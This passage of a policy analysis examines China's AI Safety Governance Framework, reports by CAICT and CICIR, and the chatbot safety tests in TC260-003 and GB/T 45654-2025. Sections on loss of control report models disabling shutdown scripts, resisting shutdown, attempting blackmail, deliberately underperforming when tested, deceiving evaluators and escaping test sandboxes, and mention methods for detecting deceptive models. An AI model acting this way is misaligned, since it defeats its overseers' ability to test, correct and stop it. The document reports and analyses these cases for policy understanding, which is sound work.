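CAICT's role is harder to establish. Version 1.0 has no acknowledgements. Sheehan and Singer report that those in version 2.0 include the country's most influential "government-adjacent technical organizations", along with laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. CAICT fits that description, but neither Sheehan and Singer nor the official notice for version 3.0 mentions it. CAICT had ample opportunity to contribute as a member of TC260's working groups, but a foreign partner still has no good grounds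 for treating a CAICT expert as one of the Framework's authors. Even an acknowledgement would prove only that CAICT took part, not which passages it wrote or whether it agreed with the rest.

English-language state media tend to leave out these organisations. In *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, Lin (2025) wrote in *Science and Technology Daily* that "the Chinese government" had drafted 2.0 with help from institutes and companies. China Daily's introduction to the Wen interview also credited 3.0 to the government, although the cover of 3.0 names only TC260. Readers who first learn of the text from such reports will think it ranks higher than it does.

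### How the wording on loss of control changed

TC260 had mentioned long-term AI risks before it wrote the Framework. In a February 2024 technical document, it suggested that AI providers pay attention to risks such as deception, self-replication and self-modification, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. The committee did not say how providers should test for these risks.

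Version 1.0 describes a full scenario under the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future", in which AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. It is the last of the 26 risks, in the group on ethics, after discrimination and the disruption of the traditional social order. The official English is a little more definite than the Chinese. In The Straits Times's rendering of the Chinese, such a future "could not be ruled out" and might lead AI to compete with humans for control. The official English omits both the double negative and the idea of competition.

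The 2025 version of the AI Safety Governance Framework described how loss of control might begin. AI could make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and only then gather resources, replicate and seek power. The new version also added a fifth principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Preventing what had been a remote possibility at the end of a list was now one of the aims of the whole text. In a commentary on the CAC's website, reported by China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in governance logic. He said the core objective had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control.

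By 2026, the framework treated some loss-of-control risks as present rather than future. Version 3.0 still includes AI that escapes human control among derivative risks, but TC260 now also lists models that depart from expected behaviour under *inherent* risks, alongside hallucination. To complete a task, such a model may take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports. Some models rewrote or disabled scripts meant to shut them down. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. A few broke out of an isolated test environment and intruded into real systems to improve their scores.

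In this version, the model pursues an ordinary goal and gets past whatever is in the way, without needing self-awareness or a hunger for power. Many AI safety researchers describe the problem this way, and a laboratory can test for it. The box does not name any company. Both American and Chinese models had given cause for concern that summer. The Straits Times mentions a July intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents and an August test in which Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the controls of Britain's AI Security Institute.

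The fifth principle also became more specific. It now describes loss of control over agents' behaviour as a prominent risk, and it ends with the aim that AI always remain under human control. Xi Jinping had used almost the same words at the World AI Conference in Shanghai two months earlier. The Framework's concern with control predates his speech, but after it the drafters could not easily have left the phrase out.

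Some passages on "loss of control" in the three versions are about something other than AI escaping human control. Version 1.0 uses the phrase for failures of AI in finance, energy or transport after misuse or an outside attack. Version 2.0 warns of loss of control over *knowledge* of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which is a proliferation concern. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. It distinguishes between a thing no longer working according to rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to operate and manage it. A model that ignores a shutdown command while engineers can still cut the power fits only the first sense. Chinese and foreign experts at a dialogue could agree that the risk is serious while one side means a malfunction and the other an irreversible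 takeover.

### Whom the text addresses

Several features of the Framework suggest that it addresses foreign readers. TC260 publishes its own English translation with each version. The opening of version 1.0 describes the Framework as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, the set of proposals for international AI rules that Xi announced in October 2023, and to promote consensus among governments, international organisations and companies. Version 1.0 also supports a new AI institution within the UN framework and a greater voice for developing countries. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies made the same case for version 3.0, calling it a practical reference for global AI safety governance and stressing help for the Global South. His remarks appeared in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), on the website of China's national radio.

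The English translation also shapes how foreigners understand the text, whose contents support either "safety" or "security". The official English title uses "safety", but *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024), a note for a law firm's clients, translates the same Chinese title with "security".

In the passage on export controls, "security" is the better translation of *anquan*. Version 1.0 lists among AI's inherent risks the danger that "certain countries" will use export restrictions and other coercive measures to disrupt the supply of chips, software and tools. The obvious target is the United States. Version 3.0 repeats the complaint and adds services, which could cover cloud computing or access to foreign models. Foreign trade restrictions are not inherent in AI as a technology, so listing them here makes sense only if *anquan* includes the security of China's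 supplies.

The complaint lets Chinese diplomats present American chip controls as a threat to AI safety, an argument that may appeal to other countries that depend on imported technology. It also supports the case for domestic suppliers. Version 1.0 follows it with advice that developers consider the security of their chips and software, and with a call for joint development of Chinese "AI chips, frameworks, and software", open-source sharing and a wider range of suppliers. Version 1.0 does not object to export controls as such, and says that companies providing models abroad should comply with export control requirements, presumably China's own.

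Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework's main audience is domestic. Version 2.0 was released at the CAC's Cybersecurity Week, a thoroughly Chinese event. If Beijing had meant it chiefly for diplomacy, it could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly, where it launched a different AI initiative. The first version had also led quickly to work on Chinese standards. The timing of 3.0 does not suggest a mainly foreign audience either. It appeared shortly before US-China talks in which AI was to feature prominently, but TC260 had released the two earlier versions in the same week of the year, with no such talks ahead.

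Chinese coverage of the 2026 release fits this reading. In the original of his interview, carried by the Hangzhou news site 杭州网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen told state television viewers that the Framework was not mandatory but that regulators could use it as a ruler to measure companies, which is a message for Chinese firms. The preface to 3.0 begins with technical advances and the risks they bring, and does not mention the Global AI Governance Initiative. The English translation gives the text a second audience with little extra work, but most of the detail, including how to handle an agent's memory, would be of no use to a diplomat.

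### Real concern or signalling

Some analysts read the Framework's passages on extreme risk as evidence that Chinese experts and officials fear losing control of AI. Others read them as signals that let China look responsible abroad without committing it to anything, since the Framework is not binding.

People who follow Chinese AI policy closely have tended towards the first reading. AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, credited 1.0 with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks", meaning risks from the most advanced models. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in Chinese that 2.0 brought existential risks into policy considerations, which he considered one of its most important updates.

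The same worry appears in Chinese settings largely unrelated to the Framework. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned at the conference of loss of control through recursive self-improvement. The preface to 3.0 included the same warning a year later, which he may or may not have influenced. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies listed "operational loss of control" among the security risks in their guidelines on agents.

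Sceptics can point out that TC260 says less about long-term and frontier risks when it writes something closer to a rule. The February 2024 document raised deception and self-replication, but the first draft of the national standard based on it left out long-term risks, according to the FAR.AI talk. AI Safety in China found that a later TC260 guide to AI emergency response mentions frontier risks only briefly. Control of political content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules so far, and Sheehan and Singer expect that to continue. They describe Beijing's record on AI safety as mostly symbolic rhetoric, but say the more technical Framework 2.0 may be giving that rhetoric "real weight".

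The drafters' publicity for 3.0 also gives the sceptics some support. In the 央广网 report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data centre said that the authorities most needed to improve routine testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Li discussed sandboxes and combining companies' own assessments with outside checks and official inspections. Neither mentioned AI escaping human control. This is weak evidence, because a short news report includes only selected quotations, but it suggests that the drafters spend most of their time on more ordinary problems. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT has given loss of control "medium-low priority" because it thinks the danger unlikely in the near term.

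At least some of the drafters evidently follow AI safety research and consider it relevant to Chinese developers. Signalling alone does not explain the changes well, because the 2024 version already had a sentence about AI seizing power, which would have served that purpose. The drafters later added models that fake poor test results and disable shutdown scripts, and listed them beside everyday defects such as hallucination. These additions give engineers a list of things to look for but are of little use to foreign diplomats.

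The framework's text alone does not show that the leadership gives these risks priority. Many organisations worked on it, possibly with different motives. An engineer may have written a paragraph out of real alarm, and an official may have approved it because it would appeal to an international audience. The concern may also be sincere but different from that of foreign scientists. Sheehan and Singer suggest that the Party fears AI escaping human control partly because such AI would also escape the Party's control.

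Comparing the texts refutes the claim that Chinese official bodies ignore loss of control, and shows that their treatment of it became more specific in each version. The comparison cannot show how regulators would rank this risk against political content or economic growth when a company is ready to release a product. A case in which a Chinese regulator delayed a model's release because the model had deceived its testers would be better evidence.

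## What CAICT and CICIR publish about AI risk

Many organisations worked on the Framework, so it is hard to tell who contributed what. CAICT and CICIR also publish their own texts. CAICT writes mainly for Chinese companies that build or use AI, while CICIR writes about relations between states. CICIR published its most important recent passage on AI on the day a US president arrived in Beijing.

### CAICT's earlier white papers

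CAICT already had a white paper on AI safety when New America profiled it in 2018, but it at first focused more on the uses of generative AI than on its dangers. According to CSIS, its white paper on AI-generated content, finished before ChatGPT launched, concentrated on consumer uses such as e-commerce, film and news.

CAICT has taken two approaches to AI risk. A white paper on trustworthy AI in 2021 and a "blue book" on AI governance in 2024 dealt with general requirements for the technology. An AI security framework in 2022 and a report on risk governance in 2024 drew more on companies' experience. CAICT's latest study, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), builds on all four. The 44-page report covers AI safety governance in 2025.

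The political scientist Jeff Ding translated part of a slide version of the *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* in his newsletter, ChinAI. He found that the report's four authors were affiliated with CAICT, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security (which runs the police) and an AI industry alliance. The involvement of people from two ministries gives the report more weight than work by CAICT researchers alone, but it does not mean that either ministry approved it.

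In the report's survey of Chinese policy, CAICT lists the State Council's plan to spread AI through the economy, the CAC's campaigns against misuse and a guide from MIIT's own AI standards committee. It omits the Framework, which TC260 had revised four months earlier, even though the report's headings for "inherent" and "derivative" problems use the Framework's vocabulary. CAICT may have found the Framework too general for companies. Rivalry between MIIT and the CAC may also explain the omission, since New America had read earlier CAICT white papers as bids for influence. Either way, foreign readers should not treat the report as a commentary on the Framework.

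### The risks CAICT names

The first technical risks CAICT lists are polluted training data, models whose workings nobody can explain, and hallucination. In its own tests, language models hallucinated in more than 10 percent of outputs, and models that also handle images or other media did so in more than 30 percent. It also says attacks are becoming easier because anyone can now try to trick a model in ordinary language, while defenders have to protect the data, the model and the development process separately.

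Other risks come from the way people use AI. CAICT warns that attackers can hijack AI agents through the tools the agents call, and that people can easily misuse open-source models. It cites Ollama, a program for running models such as DeepSeek's on one's own computers. By default, Ollama left a port open without a password. The social harms include emotional dependence on chatbots, biased hiring software and large amounts of false information.

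CAICT discusses loss of control in a passage on growing capabilities. It reports that OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 out of 100 tests, even though researchers had told it to allow shutdown. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 84 percent of runs of a test in which it faced shutdown. Some reasoning models behaved more safely when they recognised they were being tested. TC260 put similar examples into version 3.0 of the Framework eight months later. Both bodies could have taken the examples from the same public research, so the resemblance does not show that CAICT influenced the drafters.

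CAICT treats these incidents as present problems but superhuman AI as a distant one. In the report's last paragraph, under the long-term outlook, it writes that AI may surpass human intelligence and even become self-aware, and that nobody can be sure it would act in line with humanity's core interests. This fits the "medium-low priority" that CAICT reportedly gives to loss of control. The institute also says that current analysis rests on today's technology and known risks, and that people must admit the limits of their understanding.

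### The evidence CAICT uses

The publications cite foreign research, including Stanford University's annual AI Index and experiments by Palisade Research, an American group that tests dangerous behaviour in models. Ding also noticed a paper from a German cybersecurity centre in the slides. He concluded that Chinese scholars and policymakers are "very plugged into" developments in global AI governance.

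However, the sources vary in quality. CAICT cites a news site about technology in education for the blackmail figure, not Anthropic. Two footnotes contain a tag that ChatGPT adds to the links it supplies, so somebody on the team probably used ChatGPT to look for sources. The slides include a chess game in which ChatGPT accepted DeepSeek's false claim that the rules had changed. Ding traced this example to a YouTube video. The slides also mention KawaiiGPT, a black-market tool that can be installed in under five minutes. Ding quotes an analysis that found the tool technically underwhelming.

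Most of the alarming examples are American. Besides o3 and Claude, CAICT describes a lawsuit by parents who blame ChatGPT for their son's suicide, and another that accuses the software company Workday of age discrimination. Chinese companies appear mostly as models of good practice. Part of the imbalance arises because American laboratories publish a good deal about their own models' failures. But CAICT thanks Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu in its foreword for their help, and an institute that depends on such companies has little reason to look for their failures. CAICT doesn't name the models that behaved better in testing, but says they had up to 671 billion parameters, which is the size of DeepSeek's R1.

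### Remedies and industry promotion

CAICT recommends that companies combine management and technical measures during development, deployment and use. A company should set up a team responsible for AI risk, decide which risks it will accept, and assess a system at the start of a project and again after any major change. Its engineers should screen training data, attack their own models before release, filter harmful requests and watermark the output. Once the product is in use, the company should watch for problems such as users who spend too long with a chatbot.

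CAICT describes several ways to test for models that appear to follow rules while breaking them. Researchers can mislead a model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use, so that it cannot adjust its behaviour accordingly. They can also disguise a test of dangerous abilities as a routine task, or monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. CAICT credits these ideas only to Western organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British group that studies deceptive AI. It names no Chinese company that uses these methods and proposes no rule requiring them. A CAICT engineer could therefore discuss deceptive models knowledgeably with a foreign scientist without revealing anything about Chinese practice.

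The advice on everyday problems has many more Chinese examples. The Postal Savings Bank of China combines a list of sensitive words with a small model that filters both questions and answers, which CAICT says greatly reduced the risk of improper output. A branch of China Mobile uses large models to sort security alerts. CAICT gives no figures for either example, and it thanks both companies in the foreword. About seven of the 44 pages describe similar practices in finance, medicine, transport, energy and telecommunications. CAICT also recommends several of its own products, including its safety benchmark and its database of AI vulnerabilities.

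CAICT's promotion of the industry shapes its argument as well as its examples. It argues that safety matters because unsolved problems hold back the benefits of AI, and it wants a "safety core" inside the "flywheel" of development. It approves of what it sees as a worldwide shift in attention from large-scale risks to the practical ones that slow adoption. As evidence, it points out that France renamed the 2025 "safety summit" an "action summit".

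In the same month, CAICT published a separate report on the industry's growth, *人工智能产业发展研究报告* (2026). In the foreword, CAICT welcomes AI's progress from "intelligent tool" to "symbiotic partner", while in the safety report it worries about people becoming too attached to such partners. The two views are compatible, but CAICT is interested in safety largely because it wants AI to be reliable enough to sell, so a foreign partner who proposes slower development is likely to get little sympathy.

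### CICIR's essay of May 2026

CICIR, by contrast, treats AI as a problem between great powers. On May 13, 2026, the day Donald Trump arrived in Beijing, it published *The Great Changes in the World* (2026), an essay on how China and the United States could coexist. The essay's only credited author is a research group at CICIR's Institute of American Studies.

The research group begins by quoting Xi and argues that the old international order is breaking down before a new one exists. It writes that past transitions often brought conflict, and that the most recent ones came only after great wars. In its view, relations between China and the United States have entered a "strategic stalemate", and the two countries need a framework of "constructive strategic stability" to get through it.

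The group wants such stability in AI, among other areas. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarises the passage on AI in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. CICIR's authors cite the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by an international panel of scientists, to show that AI is advancing rapidly and that its risks concern the whole world. Their example is Mythos, the Anthropic model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself. They warn that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, information, financial and social security problems. They conclude that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world towards effective governance.

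The warning is close to what many foreign scientists say and rests partly on their work. The conclusion about leadership is more distinctive, because Chinese official proposals usually stress the United Nations and developing countries. AI Safety in China also reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote, a day after CICIR's essay, that governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. The two positions are compatible if Beijing and Washington start the work and others join later, but they suggest different first steps. CICIR's argument supports bilateral talks, which the two leaders agreed to that week.

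### Whether the essay is an official view

Zenel Garcia (2026), who teaches at the US Army War College, makes the strongest case for treating the essay as nearly official in *Lost in Translation*. He bases his argument on CICIR's ties to the MSS and to the Party's top foreign affairs body. He argues that CICIR's publications either explain the leadership's thinking to other officials or supply the leadership with analysis. He concludes that the essay is closer to an official assessment than to scholarship.

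The best support for this is the phrase "constructive strategic stability". Shi's *How China and the US can coexist peacefully* reports that CICIR used it on May 13 and Xi raised it with Trump on May 14. The White House then accepted it, according to CISS's *Da Wei Publishes Article in Contemporary International Relations* (2026). CICIR could hardly have persuaded Xi overnight, so its researchers more likely knew the phrase in advance or had helped to prepare it. Bishop's *US-China summit outcomes; Constructive relationship of strategic stability* (2026) describes the concept as "long in the works".

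Garcia's main argument concerns a different phrase, "strategic stalemate", which is Mao Zedong's term for the second phase of a long war, when the weaker side builds up its strength before going on the offensive. Garcia acknowledges that neither Xi nor the foreign ministry had used it publicly since the summit. He takes this as a sign that the term comes from the intelligence services and reflects their internal thinking. But public use by officials would also have supported the claim that CICIR speaks for the leadership, so his reading is hard to test. The term was also in wider use. A commentator whom Bishop quotes used it that same week to sum up the views of prominent university scholars.

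Garcia also compares the Chinese text with its English version. The Chinese phrase "seeking cooperation through struggle" becomes "struggle as a tool for cooperation and stability" in English. He is right that a Chinese official would recognise a Maoist formula that most foreigners would miss. But both versions use the word "struggle", and CICIR released the text during a state visit, which suggests that it wanted attention from abroad. The text is therefore unlikely to reveal the institute's private thinking.

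The status of the passage on AI remains unclear. Xi's use of the stability formula shows that CICIR knew the leadership's general line, but not that the leadership shares CICIR's view that only two countries can lead on AI. The *People's Daily*, a much more authoritative source than CICIR, supported only part of the argument when it described AI safety just before the summit as a challenge the two countries share.

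### What CICIR's researchers sign

Three weeks later, Li Yan, who directs the office of CICIR's president, drew quite different lessons from Mythos in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026). Li mentions that Anthropic restricted access because it feared misuse, but interprets the decision as an attempt to keep its lead. In Li's view, Anthropic had in effect created "an exclusive AI club" by giving access only to selected companies and the American and British governments.

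Li concludes that China needs technology it controls itself, because a blockade on advanced models, computing power and standards would gravely threaten its security. Li also sees an opportunity for China to offer its own model of governance, and calls for multilateral cooperation along the lines of Xi's 2023 initiative. The article does not warn about loss of control or suggest that China and the United States should lead together.

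CICIR's research group uses the American model to show why two rivals need each other, while Li uses the same model to show why one of them must become independent. A government could pursue both aims at once, but a reader of only the essay or only the article would misjudge how much people at the institute agree.

The emphasis was different before models became more capable. In January 2024, CICIR researcher Li Zheng wrote for the website China-US Focus that AI was at an early stage and its risks and benefits were hard to predict. He argued that no one could risk ignoring the benefits or falling behind in international competition. Li Yan, writing later, shared the fear of falling behind but had a particular American model to worry about.

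In a journal article summarised in Sinification's *Strategic Stability, Structural Strain* (2026), CICIR vice-president Zhang Jian describes an increasingly multipolar order in which China connects the United States, Europe and Russia, and says Europe should become more independent of Washington. He does not discuss AI, but his view leaves more room for Europe in AI governance than the essay does. In the same issue, Da Wei of Tsinghua University and a doctoral student proposed a compromise in which the order has two cores and middle powers can still choose between them.

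### Chen Yixin's call for a risk control system

CICIR belongs to the Ministry of State Security's system. In September 2026 the minister, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that his article appeared in a magazine published by the CAC.

Chen lists political risks first. He writes that hostile forces use generative AI and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict, which threatens China's "political, institutional and ideological security". He also writes that AI makes it easier to find software vulnerabilities and attack critical infrastructure. According to Chen, foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect sensitive data, and careless Chinese users hand over more by entering such data into foreign AI products. His list also includes foreign restrictions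 on technology, the growing role of algorithms in war, and laws that lag behind the technology.

His remedies are mostly domestic. He wants stronger security reviews, closer coordination between departments, a supervision platform that gives early warning, more research into chips and software, and faster legislation. On foreign affairs, he opposes "hegemonism and technological barriers" and supports fair and open international rules.

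Chen and the CICIR research group are both concerned about what AI means for security, but otherwise they differ considerably. In China Daily's account, Chen presents foreign powers mainly as a source of danger. He does not mention AI escaping human control or propose that China and the United States lead together. Li Yan's article, which emphasizes self-reliance and blockades, is much closer to Chen's position than the institute's own essay is.

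The setting explains some of the difference. CICIR was writing for a summit at which both governments wanted calmer relations, while Chen was writing for Chinese officials in a regulator's magazine. The newspaper summary of Chen's article may also have left out passages on other risks. But as far as the summary shows, the minister did not put loss of control near the top of his concerns, as the May essay would have suggested if it represented the view of the MSS. Chen's article is a better guide than the essay to what the ministry worries about.

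### Reports, unsigned essays and signed articles

The form of a text helps a reader judge whose view it expresses. An organisation that publishes an institutional report, as CAICT does, puts its name and serial number on the cover and takes responsibility for the whole text. Such a report is good evidence of what the institute will tell companies to do and what its experts will say at a meeting, but weaker evidence of what the ministry has decided. CAICT asks readers for criticism and corrections in its foreword, which a regulator issuing a rule would not do.

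Because CICIR's essay is unsigned, the institute's leaders cannot later dismiss it as one colleague's opinion. They therefore have reason to make sure it contains nothing that would embarrass them or their superiors. This makes the essay better evidence than a signed article of what those superiors would tolerate in public. It does not prove that they agree, and AI Safety in China presents it among expert views that "do not reflect official government policy".

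A signed article does not commit the institute to the views in it. Li Yan can accuse Anthropic of building a club without making that CICIR's position, and Zhang Jian can publish an argument that fits poorly with his own institute's essay. The views of a vice-president or of the person who runs the president's office deserve more attention than a junior researcher's, because senior staff know more about what the leadership wants and have more to lose by misjudging it.

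However, a signature does not always lower a text's rank. Chen's signed article outranks everything that CICIR and CAICT publish, because under Miller's rule rank depends on the issuer's position, and Chen is a minister.

### Internal reports and foreign readers

CAICT and CICIR both advise the government but do not publish this advice, so the texts that matter most to China's leaders are probably not public. An internal paper can discuss China's weaknesses, criticise another ministry or recommend a concession to Washington, all of which would be awkward in a published one. The published texts show what an institute is willing to say in public, which may differ from what it tells its superiors.

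Some of these texts may also have been shaped by the need to persuade foreign readers. Li Yan and Li Zheng both wrote for China-US Focus, which publishes in English as well as Chinese, so they had reason to choose arguments that would persuade Americans. CICIR may have cited the International AI Safety Report because it agrees with the findings, or because American readers already trust the source. CAICT's report is less likely to have been written with foreigners in mind, since it is in Chinese and full of practical advice on matters such as software patches and access rights. But CAICT still has reason to please the companies it works with and the ministry that supervises it.

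Readers can reduce the uncertainty by looking for the same claim in texts for different audiences. The danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, appears in CAICT's advice to companies, CICIR's essay, Li Yan's article and Chen's call to Chinese officials. The idea that China and the United States should lead on AI governance together appears only in the essay. CICIR may have pressed this idea more strongly in private, or may have written the passage for the American delegation.

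## From advisory text to binding requirement

Companies face no penalty for ignoring CAICT's advice or the Framework. But some texts that began as advice now help determine whether a Chinese company can offer a chatbot to the public, while other advice has disappeared. Tracing particular requirements from one document to the next helps show which advice will matter.

### The order of Chinese documents

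Chinese documents on AI can be roughly ranked by how binding they are. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, passes laws. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations. The CAC and the ministries issue departmental rules, which make up most of China's binding AI rules. Standards are not legislation, but companies must comply with mandatory national standards, which have the prefix GB. Companies may ignore recommended standards, marked GB/T, unless a rule, a regulator or a contract makes compliance a condition of something they want.

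| Type of document | Issuer | Binds companies? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Yes | Cybersecurity Law |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Yes | Network data security regulations (2024) |
| Departmental rule | CAC, ministries | Yes | Generative AI measures (2023) |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | Market regulator and SAC | Yes | GB 45438-2025 on labelling |
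| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | Market regulator and SAC | Not by itself | GB/T 45654-2025 on generative AI |
| Technical document | TC260 | No | TC260-003; the Framework |
| Think tank report | An institute such as CAICT | No | CAICT's safety governance report |

TC260 produces documents that vary in how binding they are. According to SESEC, it prepares both kinds of national standard, guides to implementing them, and technical documents that it may later turn into national standards. It also still issues purely advisory texts. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) describes the committee's May 2026 ethics guidelines as a principle-based reference.

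The hierarchy ranks documents by type, so a document's rank does not show how much it affects developers. When China revised its Cybersecurity Law, which sits near the top, legislators added a clause on AI, but *AI Safety in China* reports that the clause introduced no new legal requirements. A technical document several levels lower has changed developers' practices far more.

The Framework is a technical document and does not bind companies, though Chinese official writers sometimes group it with rules that do. The foreword to *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (王, 郝 and colleagues, 2025), a report from the body that manages China's internet domain names, lists both the Framework and the binding 2023 generative AI measures as "policy documents".

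### How regulators can use a text that binds nobody

Rules often require companies to make a product safe without defining safety. An official who has to judge a chatbot needs criteria, and a document from a committee that the CAC steers is an obvious place to find them. A company that cannot predict the official's questions has good reason to prepare from the same document. This is how the Framework can serve as the "ruler" that Wen Yuheng described on state television. Wen also said in the interview that companies that follow the text voluntarily will earn more trust from users, but this commercial incentive seems weaker, since few users will have read it.

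A technical standard matters most when the regulator controls something the company needs, and in China that is registration. Sheehan (2024) describes in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* how the CAC's algorithm registry changed. Under the recommendation algorithm rules of 2021, a provider whose algorithm could influence public opinion had to submit fairly basic information within ten working days of starting the service. When chatbots spread in 2023, regulators began to withhold acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe, so what was still formally a registration procedure began to work like a licence.

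Advisory texts also suit the CAC for bureaucratic reasons. In the usual process, as Sheehan describes it, a CAC bureau drafts a rule and circulates it first to the agency's other bureaus and then to other ministries. The public comments on a draft, and the ministries see the revised text before it becomes final. Other agencies can demand additions in return for signing. Sheehan thinks the market regulator, which enforces antitrust law, probably got the ban on monopolistic uses of recommendation algorithms added this way. A technical document presumably involves less bargaining. Geopolitechs argues that the CAC has been in no hurry to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates of the Framework.

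### The tests for chatbots

The best-documented path from advice to requirement began in April 2023, when the CAC published draft rules on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) explains that the draft would have required providers to ensure that training data and output were "true and accurate". Companies could hardly have complied, because language models often invent facts. After a lively public debate, the CAC and six other agencies issued a much less restrictive version in July. Article 17 of these Interim Measures requires providers to carry out a security assessment if their services can shape public opinion or mobilise people, but it does not specify what a model must score.

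TC260 supplied the scores in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which it published as a draft in October 2023 and in final form on February 29, 2024. SESEC describes this document, usually called TC260-003, as a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. TC260 wrote that providers "must follow" its requirements and should submit their assessment reports when they register. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and the start-up Zhipu were among the drafting organisations, so some developers helped write the requirements they would later be assessed against.

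The test covers 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern politics and public order, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or promoting terrorism. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

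A company starts with its training data and may not use a source in which more than 5 percent of the material is "illegal and unhealthy". Its staff then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole training set, and at least 96 percent must be free of all 31 risks. Software checks a larger sample, of which at least 98 percent must pass.

The company next tests the model's answers. It writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions, draws at least 1,000 at random and has people judge the answers. It repeats the test using keywords, and again using a classifier, a model trained to sort content into categories. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable by each method.

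A chatbot could do very well on this test by refusing every question, so TC260 added two more. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample that it should answer, which includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Developers therefore cannot satisfy the censors by making a chatbot refuse all political questions, because it has to answer many of them acceptably.

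In April 2025 these tests became part of a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). The standard, numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1 that year. It builds on TC260-003 and keeps almost all of its numbers.

| Test | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
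|---|---|---|
| Illegal or unhealthy material in a data source | At most 5% | Same, in the main text |
| Training data checked by people | 4,000 items, at least 96% acceptable | Same for each type of data, in a reference appendix |
| Training data checked by software | 10% of the data, at least 98% acceptable | Same for each type of data, in the appendix |
| List of banned or sensitive keywords | At least 10,000 | Same, in the appendix |
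| Bank of questions for testing answers | At least 2,000 | Same, covering every language and medium offered, in the appendix |
| Acceptable answers | At least 90% of 1,000 sampled | 90% in the main text, sampling method in the appendix |
| Questions the model should refuse | Bank of 500; refuses at least 95% of 300 sampled | Same, in the appendix |
| Questions the model should answer | Bank of 500; refuses at most 5% of 300 sampled | Same, in the appendix |

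The numbers are less strict than they look. TC260 used "should" for the sizes of the keyword list and the 2,000-question bank, and provisions with "should" do not affect the overall result of an assessment. The 2025 standard puts the bank sizes and most of the pass rates in an appendix labelled "for reference". The only figures from the table that remain in the main text are the 5 percent limit on bad sources and the 90 percent rate for answers.

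The 90 percent pass rate is also an average over all the risks. Suppose a company writes the minimum of 50 questions about separatism for a bank of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25. The model could answer all 25 unacceptably and still pass if it did well on the other subjects. A regulator would surely object to such a model, but for reasons other than its pass rate.

### Where the binding force comes from

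Neither text contains a penalty. Under TC260-003, a company may assess itself or hire an outside assessor. It marks each provision as met, not met or not applicable. If it assesses itself, three responsible people, including its legal representative, sign the report. A company that misses a requirement can explain that another measure achieves the same effect. TC260 did not state which overall result is good enough for registration, so the regulator decides.

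The 2025 standard states in its introduction that it mainly concerns services able to shape opinion or mobilise people, and that it supports registration, testing and evaluation. A departmental rule creates the duty to register, the recommended standard provides the criteria, and the CAC has the power to make a company wait. Although the standard is not binding on its own, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public would be unwise to treat it as optional.

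It is less certain how strictly regulators apply the numerical thresholds. *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), an overview from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, questions how far companies will heed such standards while rushing to develop new models. It also criticises China's standards body for often delaying publication. The text of the 2025 standard, for example, appeared on TC260's website two months after the standard was issued. Outsiders can know what companies are supposed to submit, but not how often the CAC has rejected a company for narrowly missing the required score.

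### Advice that became mandatory and advice that vanished

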